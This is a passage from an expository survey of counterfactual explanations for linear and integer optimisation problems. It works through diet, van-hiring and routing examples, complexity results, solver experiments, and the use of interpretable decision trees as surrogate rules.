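In the weak version, a program has to choose new data together with a ration that is optimal for that data. Kurtz and colleagues use duality, the principle behind the one-line proof for the cattle feed, to express optimality as a few inequalities.

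Let y hold a nonnegative price for each nutrient, and suppose that no food contains nutrients worth more than the food itself costs, so Aᵀy ≤ c. Then for every ration that meets the requirements,

b·y ≤ (Ax)·y = x·(Aᵀy) ≤ c·x

The required nutrients are therefore never worth more than the ration costs. If the two ends are equal, no ration can be cheaper, so x is optimal. The strong duality theorem adds that every optimal ration has nutrient prices that make the two ends equal. The weak version therefore becomes:

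- minimise the distance between (c, A, b) and the present data
- subject to c·x ≤ b·y, Aᵀy ≤ c and Ax ≥ b
- with x favoured, (c, A, b) within the limits on the mutable parameters, and x and y not negative.

In the diet problem, only fat has a price, f per gram. Supplier 1's wheat contains 2 g of fat and costs 300, so f is at most 150. For the two ends to be equal, the buyer must pay f for beans, which contain 1 g of fat, and f/2 for rice, which contains half a gram. The price cuts are therefore smallest when f is 150, which makes the price of beans 150 and the price of rice 75.

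In an ordinary linear program, c, A and b are known. Here they may be unknown, so expressions such as c·x multiply one unknown by another. Such a problem is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in the data if the ration and nutrient prices are fixed, and vice versa, but not in all of them together. Kurtz and colleagues prove that all three versions are NP-hard in general, even if only the data in the constraints can change.

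The set of valid changes can also be non-*convex*, meaning that a straight line between two of its points can leave the set. Suppose a third supplier also sells wheat for 500, and a donor wants to subsidise supplier 2 or 3 so that the buyer depends less on supplier 1. A subsidy of 200 to either one is enough, because it lowers that supplier's price to 300. Giving each of them 100 is not enough, although this is halfway between two valid changes. If the donor can spend at most 300, she cannot give both suppliers 200, so the set splits into two separate pieces. A solver that improves its answer step by step may then stop in the piece that does not contain the best change.

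Sometimes no smallest change exists. If supplier 2 wants every optimal ration to contain her wheat, any price below 300 works, but 300 itself does not. There is no highest price below 300, so the set of valid prices is *open* at that end. The same can happen in the weak version when constraint data can change. Kurtz and colleagues give the example of minimising x subject to ax = a, where a is currently 0 and someone wants x to be at least 1. Any positive a, however small, forces x to equal 1, but a = 0 does not. Solvers work with small tolerances, so they cannot reliably distinguish a limit such as 300 or 0 from values very close to it.

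### A substitution that makes the relative version easy

The relative version needs no nutrient prices, because the favoured ration only has to be affordable:

- minimise the distance between (c, A, b) and the present data
- subject to c·x ≤ α × the present optimal cost, and Ax ≥ b
- with the same limits on x and the data.

The program still multiplies unknown prices by unknown amounts. Kurtz and colleagues remove these products by replacing each one with a single unknown. For supplier 2's wheat, the program chooses the amount q and the total bill B = pq, where p is the price. The budget then limits the sum of the bills. A price limit such as 0 ≤ p ≤ 1,000 becomes 0 ≤ B ≤ 1,000q, which is linear. Nutrients work the same way, with the total fat from the wheat replacing its fat content per 100 g. The program then recovers the price as B/q.

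This requires several assumptions:

- No amount is negative.
- The data for one food can change independently of the data for the others.
- The limits on the data form a bounded, convex set.
- So do the favoured solutions.

Kurtz and colleagues consider these assumptions mild, but they acknowledge exceptions. A supplier who has a fixed total budget for price cuts across her products breaks the second assumption, and one who can choose only among three varieties of wheat breaks the third. A request for "either beans or rice" breaks the fourth.

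The distance also needs care because the change in the wheat price is now |B/q − 500|, which is not convex. If only one food's data can change, or if the distance is the largest single change, the program can set a limit on the change, test whether a solution exists within it, and adjust the limit by repeated halving. Otherwise, it can multiply each change by the amount bought, which gives |B − 500q| for wheat and makes the whole problem a linear program.

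But this also changes the question, which for supplier 2 becomes how to find the smallest total discount in money. That discount is 4,436.5, the amount her request would add to the cost at present prices. Beans at 150 and rice at 75 achieve this, whereas the cut in the wheat price comes to about 7,711. The weak prices are therefore among the best relative answers under this distance. Free rice with beans at 337.5 is another, although she would then sell no beans, because the buyer would get all the fat from the rice.

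### Tests on the full diet problem

In an experiment in the 2024 preprint, each of five suppliers asks which of her own prices would have to change for her to sell at least 100 g of beans and 250 g of wheat. The solver found relative explanations in at most 0.2 seconds and weak ones in 5 to 60 seconds. When nutrient contents could change too, every computation of a weak explanation hit the one-hour limit. The results for strong explanations were too unstable to report.

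Some answers look suspicious. For example, Supplier 5's weak explanation raises her prices for milk and maize meal by about 40 each. The total change is close to a million, and most of it comes from wheat, which she doesn't sell and which the data therefore list at a price of 1,000,000. Solvers often stop within about 0.01% of the best possible value. Here that tolerance is about 100, which is more than either increase, so the increases may serve no purpose.

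The published version, from 2026, replaces this experiment with one that uses a single supplier and prices from the Amman region. Each price can change by up to 50%, the solver has a time limit of 600 seconds, and the distance is the sum of the percentage changes. "Blend" is a wheat-soya blend.

| Request | Relative | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No milk or wheat, which are in short supply | Blend −22.4% | Wheat +19.3%, blend −18.3% | Wheat +19.6%, blend −18.3% |
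| 50% more maize, to clear stock | Blend −9.9% | Maize −1.1%, wheat +26.2% | As weak, to one decimal |
| At least 200 g of local lentils, rice or chickpeas | Lentils −41.9% | Lentils −50.0%, wheat +25.2% | As weak, to one decimal |

The relative answer to the maize request has the same flaw as the cheap wheat. A cheaper blend frees enough money for a ration with more maize, but the buyer has no reason to choose that ration. The strong answers barely differ from the weak ones, because a tiny extra change breaks a tie. The strong version therefore looks more practical here than it did for supplier 2, who had asked for two foods when the buyer needed only one.

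Relative answers took less than two seconds. Most of the weak and strong computations took minutes, and three of the six hit the limit.

When the nutrient contents of five foods could change as well, all the weak and strong computations ran out of time, and the strong answers got worse. For the maize request, the solver returned changes adding up to 33.2%, although the price changes in the table, which were still allowed, add up to only 27.3%. The same happened with the other two requests. The solver reported an *optimality gap* of 100%, which means that it had not ruled out a change of almost zero, so an organisation would have no basis for presenting such an answer as "the smallest change".

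Kurtz and colleagues also found that different accuracy settings could produce significantly different weak and strong answers, some of which failed their tests. They suspect open sets are the cause. The published tables leave out such cases, so they do not show how often a user would run into them.

### Tests on standard linear programs

For a larger test, Kurtz and colleagues used 98 linear programs with up to 22,275 variables from NETLIB, a public collection. Each request involved three randomly chosen variables and was typically for a 5% increase in each. The data of one, five or ten randomly chosen variables could change by up to 100%, and the favoured solution's objective value could not exceed the present optimum. They made twenty requests for each program and each number of variables with changeable data, for a total of 5,880, all for relative explanations.

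Averaged over the programs, a counterfactual explanation existed for about 40% of requests when one variable's data could change, 56% with five variables and 62% with ten. The requests were random, so these shares are weak evidence about real requests, but a supplier who controls only a few numbers will probably find that sometimes no change she can make will help.

With the substitution, computing an explanation took about as long as solving the original program. In the group with the most variables and constraints, it took about 5 seconds, compared with 17 for the original. The bilinear form took between 95 and 203 seconds there and hit the 30-minute limit in up to 6% of cases. However, the version with the substitution weights each change by the amount bought and the bilinear form does not, so part of the speedup comes from solving a different, easier problem.

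### Faster methods for the weak version

Lefebvre and Schmidt (2024), in *Computing Weak Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, use the fact that a bilinear problem becomes easy when one of its two groups of variables is fixed. Their heuristic first holds the data fixed and finds the ration and nutrient prices that come closest to meeting the conditions. It then holds the ration and prices fixed and adjusts the data. It repeats these two steps, raising the penalty for broken conditions, until every condition holds. In general the theory guarantees at best a *stationary point*, where no small adjustment gives an improvement, so a smaller change to the data may exist. The result is still a valid weak explanation if the conditions hold.

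*Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) applies the weak version to electricity grids, where operators sometimes have to justify passing over a cheap generator. In its small example, the cheapest of five generators runs at 234 MW, although it could produce 500 MW. An engineer asks why it does not produce at least 400 MW. The smallest change in demand that would raise its output to that level is an increase from 140 to 190 MW at one point in the network.

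Shadow prices would have pointed the engineer to the power line between points 4 and 5, which has by far the highest shadow price of the four full lines. But the extra demand relieves the line between points 1 and 4. A shadow price measures how much a little more capacity would save overall, not what holds back a particular generator.

To save time, Fritz and Bukhsh use records of past runs. If a constraint was binding in all of 5,000 earlier solutions, or in none, they assume the same holds for the explanation. This makes some large cases solvable, but the program may miss the smallest change, or find none, if the request requires a situation that has never occurred.

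### Choosing a version and testing the answer

The right version depends mostly on what the buyer is willing to promise. An analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Make only those data mutable that the person asking could really change, with realistic limits.
2. Add the request to the present problem and solve it. If the cost stays the same, the request already ties for best and no change is needed.
3. Use the relative version if the buyer promises to honour the request as long as the total cost stays within an agreed limit.
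4. Use the weak version if the buyer promises only to settle ties in favour of the person asking.
5. Without any promise, look for a strong explanation. It often helps to compute a weak one and go slightly further, for example to 299 for wheat instead of 300.
6. Test the rounded figures, and hand them over together with the solution they lead to.

Kurtz and colleagues give a test for each version. The strong test below is a simple form of theirs and requires solving one linear program for each item requested.

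| Version | Test with the new data | Result for supplier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | The cheapest solution with the request costs at most α times the old optimum | With wheat at 29.1 it costs 5,250.5, just over the limit |
| Weak | The lowest cost is the same with and without the request | 5,250 both times, so beans at 150 and rice at 75 pass |
| Strong | Among all solutions with the lowest cost, the smallest amount of each item is still enough | The smallest amount of beans is zero, so the same prices fail |

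The relative answer fails only because of rounding, and 29.0 would pass. None of these tests checks that a change is the smallest possible. To confirm that, the analyst needs a solver that finished with a gap close to zero.

### Looking for a wrong number

An explanation can pass its test even if the buyer's data are wrong, because the test uses the same data. Suppose the wheat really contains 1.5 g of fat per 100 g instead of 2 g. A gram of fat from wheat then costs 200, and supplier 2 could have won the order with beans at 200 and rice at 100. If she follows the tested explanation and charges 150 and 75, she gives up a quarter of that revenue because of an error in the buyer's data that she can't detect from those two figures.

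An analyst can also use the method in reverse, to find data that would make optimal a solution already known to work. Inverse optimisation was originally used this way, to estimate unknown parameters from observed decisions. Suppose the farmer with the damp maize has learned from experience that his cattle need 2.73 kg of soya meal in their feed, not the 2 kg that the model recommends. Looking for conflicting constraints did not lead him to the protein figures. If he makes the protein contents of maize and soya meal mutable and asks for at least 2.73 kg of soya meal, the smallest change, measured in percentage points, lowers the protein content of maize from 10% to 7%, its true value.

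This success depends on how distance is measured. If the farmer measures each change relative to the present figure, lowering the maize to 7% is a change of 30%. Lowering the soya meal from 40% to 32% leads to the same mix and is a change of only 20%, so the explanation would be the soya meal figure instead. If he had made only the prices mutable, the explanation would be a soya meal price of €0.20 instead of €0.50. Each answer is correct for the distance and mutable parameters he chose. The method can give him a short list of figures to check, if the wrong one is among the mutable parameters, but he would have to test the feed to find out which it is.

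## Counterfactual explanations for yes-or-no and whole-number decisions

Opening a health centre is a yes-or-no decision, whereas a buyer can order a fractional amount of wheat, such as 1,637.5 g. Yes-or-no and whole-number decisions turn the present problem into an integer program. The weak, strong and relative versions of a counterfactual explanation keep their meaning, but the duality conditions that expressed optimality for diets no longer work, so a program has to compare the favoured solutions directly with the alternatives.

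*Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, by Engelhardt and colleagues, contains a toy problem small enough to solve by hand. In everyday terms, a charity has to move 3 tonnes of supplies and can hire any of three vans:

| | Van 1 | Van 2 | Van 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €100 | €200 | €200 |
| Capacity | 1 tonne | 3 tonnes | 2 tonnes |

With prices in hundreds of euros, and each x equal to 1 if the charity hires that van and 0 otherwise, the model is:

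- minimise x1 + 2x2 + 2x3
- subject to x1 + 3x2 + 2x3 ≥ 3.

The cheapest plan is to hire only van 2, for €200. The owner of van 3 asks what would have to change for the charity to hire her van. Suppose the capacities of vans 2 and 3 can vary in whole tonnes from 0 to 4.

A total change of one tonne is enough for a weak explanation, and there are two ways to make it. If van 3 carried 3 tonnes, it would tie with van 2 at €200. If van 2 carried only 2 tonnes, the charity would need two vans, and vans 1 and 3 would tie with vans 1 and 2 at €300.

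A strong explanation requires changing the vans' capacities by two tonnes in total. One option is to reduce van 2 to 2 tonnes and increase van 3 to 3 tonnes, so that using van 3 alone is the only plan that costs €200. The other is to reduce van 2 to 1 tonne, so that using vans 1 and 3 is the only plan that costs €300.

Whole-number decisions also make the answer switch back and forth. Suppose only the load can change. With 2 tonnes to move, van 3 ties with van 2. With 4 tonnes, the charity hires vans 1 and 2 but not van 3. With 5 or 6 tonnes, the charity has to hire van 3.

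### Checking one proposed change

The tests for linear programs also work here with little change, but each run of the solver must solve an integer program, and even one of these can be hard. Checking a weak explanation takes two runs. A strong explanation needs a third run to confirm that every plan that doesn't satisfy the request has a worse objective value.

If only the right-hand side of one constraint can change, as with the load, a program can try the possible values in order of distance from the original and stop at the first that passes. But if the weights of forty items can each take ten values, there are 10⁴⁰ combinations, which is too many to try in turn.

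### A step above NP

A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. For example, a plan that costs at most €300 is itself proof that such a plan exists. A counterfactual explanation is harder to prove, because someone who presents new capacities and a plan with van 3 still has to show that no other plan is cheaper.

Engelhardt and colleagues prove that deciding whether a weak or a strong explanation exists is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, even if only the weights in a single constraint can change. This means that the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ and is as hard as any other problem there. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly with an imaginary device that answers any NP question at once.

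Their proof starts from a game. One player packs a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Before he packs, an opponent may remove up to k items, and she wins if his best packing is then worth less than K. Earlier work had shown that deciding whether she can win is complete for Σ₂ᵖ. The game becomes a question about explanations as follows:

- The present problem is the first player's packing problem.
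- The mutable parameters are the weights. Up to k of them may increase by the whole weight limit, after which those items no longer fit.
- The favoured solutions are the packings worth less than K.

A weak explanation exists exactly when the opponent can win. All optimal packings have the same value, so if one is favoured, they all are. The same construction therefore also works for the strong version.

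As a result, no efficient method can translate every such question into an ordinary integer program unless the "polynomial hierarchy", a ladder of complexity classes that includes NP and Σ₂ᵖ, collapses. Most complexity theorists doubt that it does. If it does not collapse, no fast method can guarantee a change within a fixed multiple of the smallest, because even deciding whether any suitable change exists is too hard. These limits apply to the worst case, and programs can still solve many small problems.

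### When only prices can change

Changing prices does not change which plans are feasible, which makes counterfactual explanations much easier to find. In the easiest case, someone asks about her own yes-or-no decision and only her own price can change. Korikov (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Discrete Optimization*, shows that one extra run of the solver is then enough. With van 3 forced into the plan, the lowest cost is €300, for vans 1 and 3. This is €100 above the optimum, so the what-if analysis already provides the counterfactual explanation that the price of van 3 has to fall by €100 for a tie.

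Korikov and Beck (2021) allowed questions about several decisions at once, such as why order A does not arrive in two days and order B in five. The request had to fix exact values, and for many natural questions no explanation existed. Their later algorithm accepts any request that linear or quadratic constraints can express. Korikov and Beck, in *Objective-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Discrete Optimization* (2023), call it NCXplain. It works with a growing list of rival solutions:

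1. Put the present solution on the list.
2. Find the smallest change in prices for which some favoured solution costs no more than any rival on the list.
3. Solve the original problem at the new prices. If the result is no cheaper than that favoured solution, or is itself favoured, stop.
4. Otherwise add the result to the list and go back to step 2.

To see why the list has to grow, suppose a fourth van carries 3 tonnes for €250 and every price can change. At first, van 2 is the only rival on the list. Raising its price to €300 makes it cost the same as vans 1 and 3 together, and no smaller change is enough. But at these prices the solver chooses van 4, so van 4 joins the list. In the next round, the program can cut the price of van 3 to €100. Vans 1 and 3 then cost €200 together, the solver finds nothing cheaper, and the search ends.

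Only finitely many solutions can join the list, so the algorithm always finishes with the smallest change or a proof that none exists. Step 2 is the slow part because it multiplies unknown prices by unknown decisions. In tests with a 30-minute limit, NCXplain finished 191 of 240 knapsack cases with 250 to 1,000 items, and 141 of 180 cases with 6 to 12 jobs to schedule on one machine. When there were twelve jobs and the question was about three of them, it finished only 5 of 20 cases, although each original schedule had taken about 0.016 seconds to compute.

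Korikov and Beck chose test cases in which an explanation was certain to exist. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on being able to set every item's value to zero except one. If only one item in the knapsack has any value, every packing that contains it is optimal, including one with whatever other items the user wanted. A user would learn little from that explanation, though the smallest change to the values may well be more sensible.

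Some requests cannot be met by changing prices. Suppose a factory can buy zero, one or two of each of two types of machine. Buying one of each is optimal only if both prices are zero, because if the first machine of a type is worth buying at a fixed price per unit, so is the second.

### Searching by the cost of the new plan

If capacities can change, so can the list of feasible plans, and a rival may stop being one. For a single mutable constraint, Engelhardt and colleagues use the fact that total costs are whole numbers. They go through the possible costs v of the new optimal plan, and for each v look for the smallest change such that

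- some favoured plan costing exactly v is feasible, and
- every plan costing less than v is infeasible.

For the vans, this gives:

| Cost v | Plan with van 3 | Smallest change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | Van 3 | Van 3 carries 3 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| €300 | Vans 1 and 3 | Van 2 carries 2 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| €400 | Vans 2 and 3 | None possible | – |
| €500 | All three | Vans 2 and 3 carry 1 tonne each | 3 tonnes |

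At €400 the two conditions contradict each other. Vans 2 and 3 would have to carry 3 tonnes between them, but each could carry at most 1, because a van that carried more could do the job with van 1 for €300. The strong version also requires plans without van 3 that cost exactly v to be infeasible, which adds a tonne to each of the first two rows.

A real problem has too many cheaper plans to list, so the program adds them as it finds them, much as NCXplain does with rivals. As v rises, more plans have to become infeasible, so the change needed just to rule them out never shrinks. The program can stop once that change is as large as the best explanation so far, because higher values of v cannot improve on it. For the vans, the program finds a change of one tonne at €200. At €300, making van 2 too small for the load already requires a change of one tonne, so the search ends there. The explanation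 given to the owner therefore involves her own van's capacity and not van 2's.

The method does not extend well to several mutable constraints. A plan is infeasible if it breaks any one of them, and modelling this condition takes so many extra yes-or-no variables that Engelhardt and colleagues call the resulting model intractable even for small problems.

### Tests on knapsacks and paths

The main experiment covers 960 cases, half weak and half strong, with 10 to 40 items each. As in the van problem, the task is to find the cheapest set of items that reaches a required total weight. The requests were to include certain items, exclude certain items, or include at least one from a group. The data in the constraint could change by up to 5%.

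| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Smallest change found | 668 |
| No explanation within 5% | 250 |
| Unfinished after 10 hours | 42 |

All 42 unfinished cases had 30 or 40 items. Where an explanation existed, it changed the weights by only 0.25% on average. Of the 250 cases without one, 246 came from the half of the test set in which an item's cost was unrelated to its weight. In the other half, all items had similar ratios of cost to weight, so a small change in the weights was enough to swap them. How often a real organisation could find an explanation would therefore depend heavily on how similar its options are.

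In one worked example, there are ten items to choose from, the required weight is 2,358, and the cheapest choice is items 1, 2 and 7. For each of the other seven items, the paper gives the smallest change that would put it in every optimal solution. The entry for item 9 is wrong. It adds 42 to the weight of item 2, 22 to item 3 and 1 to item 9, and gives items 1, 2, 6 and 9 as the new solution, but these would weigh 2,336, which is 22 too little. The total would be exactly 2,358 if the two larger increases went to items 1 and 6 instead, so the error is probably in the table rather than the program.

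The table's column labelled cost/weight shows weight divided by cost. The paper misreads it when it offers item 9 as evidence that cost per unit of weight is a poor guide, on the grounds that the item has the best ratio in the table but needs the largest change. Item 9 costs about 4.4 per unit of weight, four times as much as the items in the solution, so the ratio was a good guide in this case. Item 0 would have been a better example, because it costs more per unit than item 3 but needs a change of only 44 to enter the solution, while item 3 needs about 65.

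Engelhardt and colleagues also tried the method on shortest paths with a limited resource, such as a driver's budget for tolls. A city might ask which tolls to change so that the best route avoids the centre. On 44 standard networks with 45 to 262 nodes, they looked for the smallest change, up to 10%, that would remove a particular stop from the path. They found a weak explanation for 22 networks, in 15 seconds on average, although five of these needed no change. About half of the new paths differed only slightly from the old ones, and the rest were completely different. They found no explanation for the other 22 networks, and the paper gives no reason.

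A complete change of plan makes it awkward to decide whether to act on the explanation. A manager may be willing to raise the priority of one order, but not if doing so changes the whole factory schedule. Korikov and Beck suggest adding a penalty for departing from the present solution, but they have not tested this.

### A decision tree that proposes changes

Goerigk and colleagues (October 2026) give up the guarantee of finding the smallest change so that their method runs faster and can change many constraints at once. Their heuristic for weak explanations uses a decision tree as a surrogate for the set of valid changes.

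The questions in the tree follow from the shape of that set. Each plan is feasible for some data and infeasible for others, and the border lies where the plan only just meets a constraint. These borders cut the space of possible data into regions. Within a region the feasible plans stay the same, so if the costs are fixed, every point in it is a valid explanation or none is. Goerigk and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that in the closest explanation every constraint that has changed lies on such a border. The tree therefore asks whether a particular plan would be feasible. For the vans, it could begin like this:

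- Can van 2 carry the load alone? If so, the change is valid only if van 3 can too.
- If not, can vans 1 and 3 carry it together? If so, the change is valid.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Draw random data around the present values, and widen the range until at least one draw is a valid explanation.
2. Test every draw by solving the problem with and without the request. Keep the plans that turn up, as possible questions for the tree.
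3. Build the tree, choosing at each point the question that best separates valid from invalid draws.
4. In each promising branch, calculate the data closest to the present values.
5. Test these candidates on the real problem, and try to move the valid ones closer still.

A mistake in the tree can waste time or lead to a larger change than necessary, but the final test uses the real model, so the explanation does not depend on the tree being right. The test allows the two costs to differ by up to 0.02% to account for the solver's tolerance.

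On 125 knapsack cases for which both the heuristics and the exact method found an explanation, the medians were:

| Method | Size of change | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact method | 36 | 989 s |
| Tree with questions about plans | 37 | 21 s |
| Standard decision tree, same refinements | 43 | 30 s |
| Standard decision tree alone | 57 | 10 s |
| Random draws alone | 77 | 10 s |

The heuristics missed another 13 cases that the exact method had solved, and found explanations in two that the exact method had not solved. A miss is a problem for whoever has to answer the question, because a heuristic that finds no explanation cannot prove that none exists.

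The comparison also slightly favours the heuristics, because they could use fractional weights and the exact method could not. This difference can matter a lot, as the van example shows. Van 2 carries exactly the 3 tonnes that the charity needs, so if its capacity fell by any amount, even less than a kilogram, the charity would have to hire two vans and van 3 would tie for a place. There is therefore no smallest reduction that changes the result. The owner of van 3 can't act on this explanation, but it is useful to an analyst because it shows that the whole plan depends on van 2's capacity, which somebody ought to check before loading.

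Goerigk and colleagues also tried 100 questions about where to open facilities to serve 50 customers, allowing every demand and capacity to change by up to 100%. They found no explanation for 18 of them. The new tree found much smaller changes than the simpler methods when the request was to close a facility, but the standard tree alone did slightly better and ran much faster when the request was to open one. No exact method can handle problems of this size, so it is unknown how close these answers are to the smallest possible change.

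### When the data come from a prediction

Many models use forecasts. A delivery company, for example, predicts today's travel times from the hour, the weather and the day of the week. A driver who is told that his usual route would be best if one road were four minutes faster still doesn't know when that might happen. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023), in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*, instead look for changes in the context, such as the hour or the weather.

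In this setting, a prediction method weights each past day by how closely it resembles today, and the optimiser picks the decision with the lowest weighted cost. A *relative* explanation is a context in which the driver's route costs no more than the recommended one. The relative version for linear programs instead compares the cost with a fixed budget. An *absolute* explanation is a context in which the driver's route is optimal, so it corresponds to a weak explanation with one favoured solution.

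With four past trips and made-up times, the calculation looks like this:

| | North route | South route |
|---|---|---|
| Two trips at midday | 20 and 22 minutes | 24 and 26 minutes |
| Two trips in the morning | 30 and 32 minutes | 25 and 27 minutes |

At midday the model gives all the weight to the midday trips and recommends the north route, which averages 21 minutes, compared with 25 for the south route. A driver who prefers the south route learns that it would be better in the morning, when it averages 26 minutes and the north route 31. If the south route had been slower on all four trips, the model could not have recommended it in any context, because its weighted average would always have been higher.

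Forel and colleagues applied the method to downtown Los Angeles, with 93 stretches of road and 1,000 past observations from Uber. The model minimised the average of the worst 30% of travel times. It recommended a northern route at midday. The closest context that favoured a given southern route differed only in the time of day, which was morning. Finding this context took about a minute. They took the result as a sign that traffic on the southern route is heavier at midday than in the early morning. That may be so, but the result doesn't prove it. In the table above, the south route is slower in the morning than at midday, and is the better choice only because the north route slows down much more.

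They also ran a test with a known right answer, which is rare in this literature. They took the best decision for a second context, asked why it was not the best in the first, and checked whether the explanation moved towards the second context. In a stocking problem, absolute explanations moved towards it almost perfectly and relative ones less closely. When they added irrelevant features, relative explanations mostly did not change them, while absolute ones still moved towards the second context whether or not the features mattered. An absolute explanation may therefore list differences that had no effect on the decision.

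People can judge a context from experience. If a dispatcher learned that the southern route would be chosen in slightly better visibility, and knew of no reason for this, she would have grounds to suspect that the prediction reflected a chance pattern in the data. A later paper by Ramírez-Ayerbe and Frejinger, which Goerigk and colleagues cite, applies relative explanations to deciding where to place facilities among competitors, where the uncertain outcome depends on the decision itself.

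### Several explanations of the same size

The van problem has two smallest changes. Suppose someone entered van 2's capacity as 3 tonnes when it is really 2.5, so the charity will leave half a tonne behind. If the owner of van 3 reads "the charity might have hired you if van 2 carried only 2 tonnes", and she knows the local vans, she may reply that van 2 can't carry 3. If she reads instead that her own van would have needed to carry 3 tonnes, she has nothing to object to. Both explanations are correct, but the search by cost returns only the second, less revealing one because it starts with the cheapest plans.

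The obvious remedy is to ask for more than one explanation. A program can rule out the explanation it has found and search again, but for forty items each search may take hours. Forel and colleagues leave the search for a varied set of explanations to future work. The tree heuristic could show the best few with little extra computation, since it already calculates a candidate for every promising branch.

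### Changes nobody can make

An explanation may depend on changes the asker cannot make. The owner of van 3 cannot make van 2 smaller, for example, and a driver cannot change the time of day. Korikov and Beck propose weighting each parameter by how hard it is to change, and adding a penalty for each additional parameter that changes to keep explanations short. They took both ideas from machine learning and had not yet tested them on optimisation problems. A cruder method that analysts can already use is to declare only the asker's own data mutable.

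The drawback is that there may be no explanation to give. If only van 3's capacity can change, 3 or 4 tonnes would give a tie, but no capacity guarantees the hire, because van 2 is still available for €200. If only her price can change, she has to charge less than €100. Korikov notes that "no change would have helped" is useful to an engineer studying what road charges can achieve, but much less useful to a person who was turned down.

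Restricting an explanation to what the asker controls also makes it less useful for finding mistakes, because it cannot reveal an error anywhere else. In the van problem, the error was in someone else's capacity. An organisation could compute two explanations, one that changes only the asker's own data, to send to her, and one in which all doubtful figures are mutable, for its analyst to check.

### What people do with a threshold

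An owner who learns that van 3 would have tied with a capacity of 3 tonnes can buy a larger van or falsely write 3 on the form instead of 2. Similarly, the patient in the example from Korikov and colleagues, who learns that an urgency of 5 would have got him an appointment next month, can exaggerate his symptoms next time. The organisation can guard against this by making only verifiable values mutable. It can look up a van's registered load and have a clinician, rather than the patient, set the urgency. The van owner's price needs no checking because the charity pays what she asks.

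Honest reactions can also make a threshold useless, because each explanation assumes that nobody else changes their inputs. In a factory example from Korikov and Beck, four jobs have priorities 4, 4, 3 and 3, and a manager wants the first two done within a week. In the explanation, their priorities rise to 5, the highest level, and the other two fall to 2. If the managers of the other two jobs respond by raising theirs to 5 as well, all four jobs have equal priority, and the first two lose the small advantage they started with.

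In a competition, a threshold also reveals something about the rivals. An owner who would have driven for €60 will ask for €99 once she knows that any bid below €100 wins. A buyer therefore has good reason to withhold the threshold while bidding is open, but less reason afterwards.

Never disclosing a threshold often deprives outsiders of the only part of the model they can judge. Korikov describes a customer whose order will take two weeks. She learns that it would have arrived within one week if she had paid $100 for express shipping instead of $30 for standard. She may answer that a week is not worth $70 and that the company should set its priorities differently. She could not have made this complaint about the model's objective without knowing the threshold.

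## Using a decision rule that people can read

An organisation can make its decisions with an interpretable rule, which acts as a surrogate for the optimiser, instead of explaining a solver's answers afterwards. *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models* (Goerigk and Hartisch, 2022) uses a small decision tree that sends each case to one of a few prepared solutions. This tree makes the decisions, whereas the tree in the search for counterfactual explanations only proposed changes to test.

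### A rule for two routes

Suppose a delivery company can reach a customer by route A or route B, and knows what each would have cost on five past days:

| Day | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10 | 14 |
| Dry | 8 | 13 |
| Dry | 13 | 12 |
| Wet | 12 | 9 |
| Wet | 15 | 11 |

The rule "if it is wet, take B; otherwise take A" costs 10 + 8 + 13 + 9 + 11 = 51 in total. Solving the problem separately each day costs 50, because B costs 1 less than A on the third dry day. Always taking A, the better of the two fixed choices, costs 58.

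The *price of interpretability* is the extra cost of using the readable rule instead of the best solution for each case. Here it is 51 − 50 = 1, or 2%. Researchers often report a score instead, which measures how much of the possible saving the rule achieves:

score = (58 − 51) ÷ (58 − 50) = 87.5%

A rule that is no better than the best single solution scores 0%, and one that is optimal every time scores 100%. The two measures can give very different impressions. If always taking A had cost 52, the same rule would have scored only 50%, although it would still cost just 2% more than the optimum. Goerigk and Hartisch give the formula for a single case, but it divides zero by zero on a day when A is the best route, so the example uses totals.

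### Choosing the questions and the solutions together

A program that builds such a rule has to choose the questions, the thresholds and the prepared solutions at the same time. Let c_j be the costs in past case j, let x^k be the solution at leaf k of the tree, and let a_jk be 1 if case j ends up at leaf k and 0 otherwise. The optimisation model is:

- minimise the sum of a_jk × (c_j · x^k) over all cases and leaves
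- subject to each case reaching exactly one leaf
- each question comparing one number with one threshold
- a_jk agreeing with the answers to the questions
- and every x^k being feasible.

Goerigk and Hartisch use the same questions in every branch, so everybody answers the same two questions, which lead to four leaves. Facts such as the weather enter the model as extra numbers that do not affect the cost.

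The objective contains products of unknowns. To remove them, the program introduces a cost z_j for each case j and requires z_j ≥ c_j · x^k − M(1 − a_jk), where M is a very large number. This constraint has an effect only at the leaf that case j reaches. The result is an ordinary integer program.

The problem is much easier once the questions are fixed. The program then adds up the costs of the cases at each leaf and solves the original problem once per leaf, which any existing solver can do. On the dry days, A costs 31 in total and B costs 39, so the dry leaf gets A. On the wet days, A costs 27 and B costs 20, so the wet leaf gets B.

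An exact method can therefore try every tree. Only thresholds between neighbouring recorded values matter, so with n numbers and N cases there are about n × N possible first questions and (n × N)² pairs of questions. The Chicago traffic data described below give about 2.9 million first questions and eight trillion pairs. The greedy heuristic finds the best first question, keeps it, and then looks for the best second one, so it is exact when the tree has only one question.

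Goerigk and Hartisch illustrate the model with a company that must carry out two of five projects as cheaply as possible. The project costs vary over ten scenarios, and the paper gives this rule:

| | Project 3 costs at most 6 | Project 3 costs more than 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Project 2 costs at most 5.5 | Choose 2 and 3 | Choose 2 and 5 |
| Project 2 costs more than 5.5 | Choose 3 and 5 | Choose 1 and 5 |

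The rule costs 63 in total, compared with a total of 53 for choosing the optimum in each scenario and 93 for the best single pair, so it scores 75%. But one of its four leaves is wrong. Two scenarios lead to "choose 2 and 5", which costs 8 in one and 7 in the other. Choosing projects 2 and 4 would cost 4 and 6, reducing the total to 58. A reader who has the cost table can find this mistake with a few additions, because she can check each leaf separately. Without the table, she is unlikely to find it, since "choose 2 and 5" looks just as sensible as "choose 2 and 4".

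### Artificial and recorded traffic

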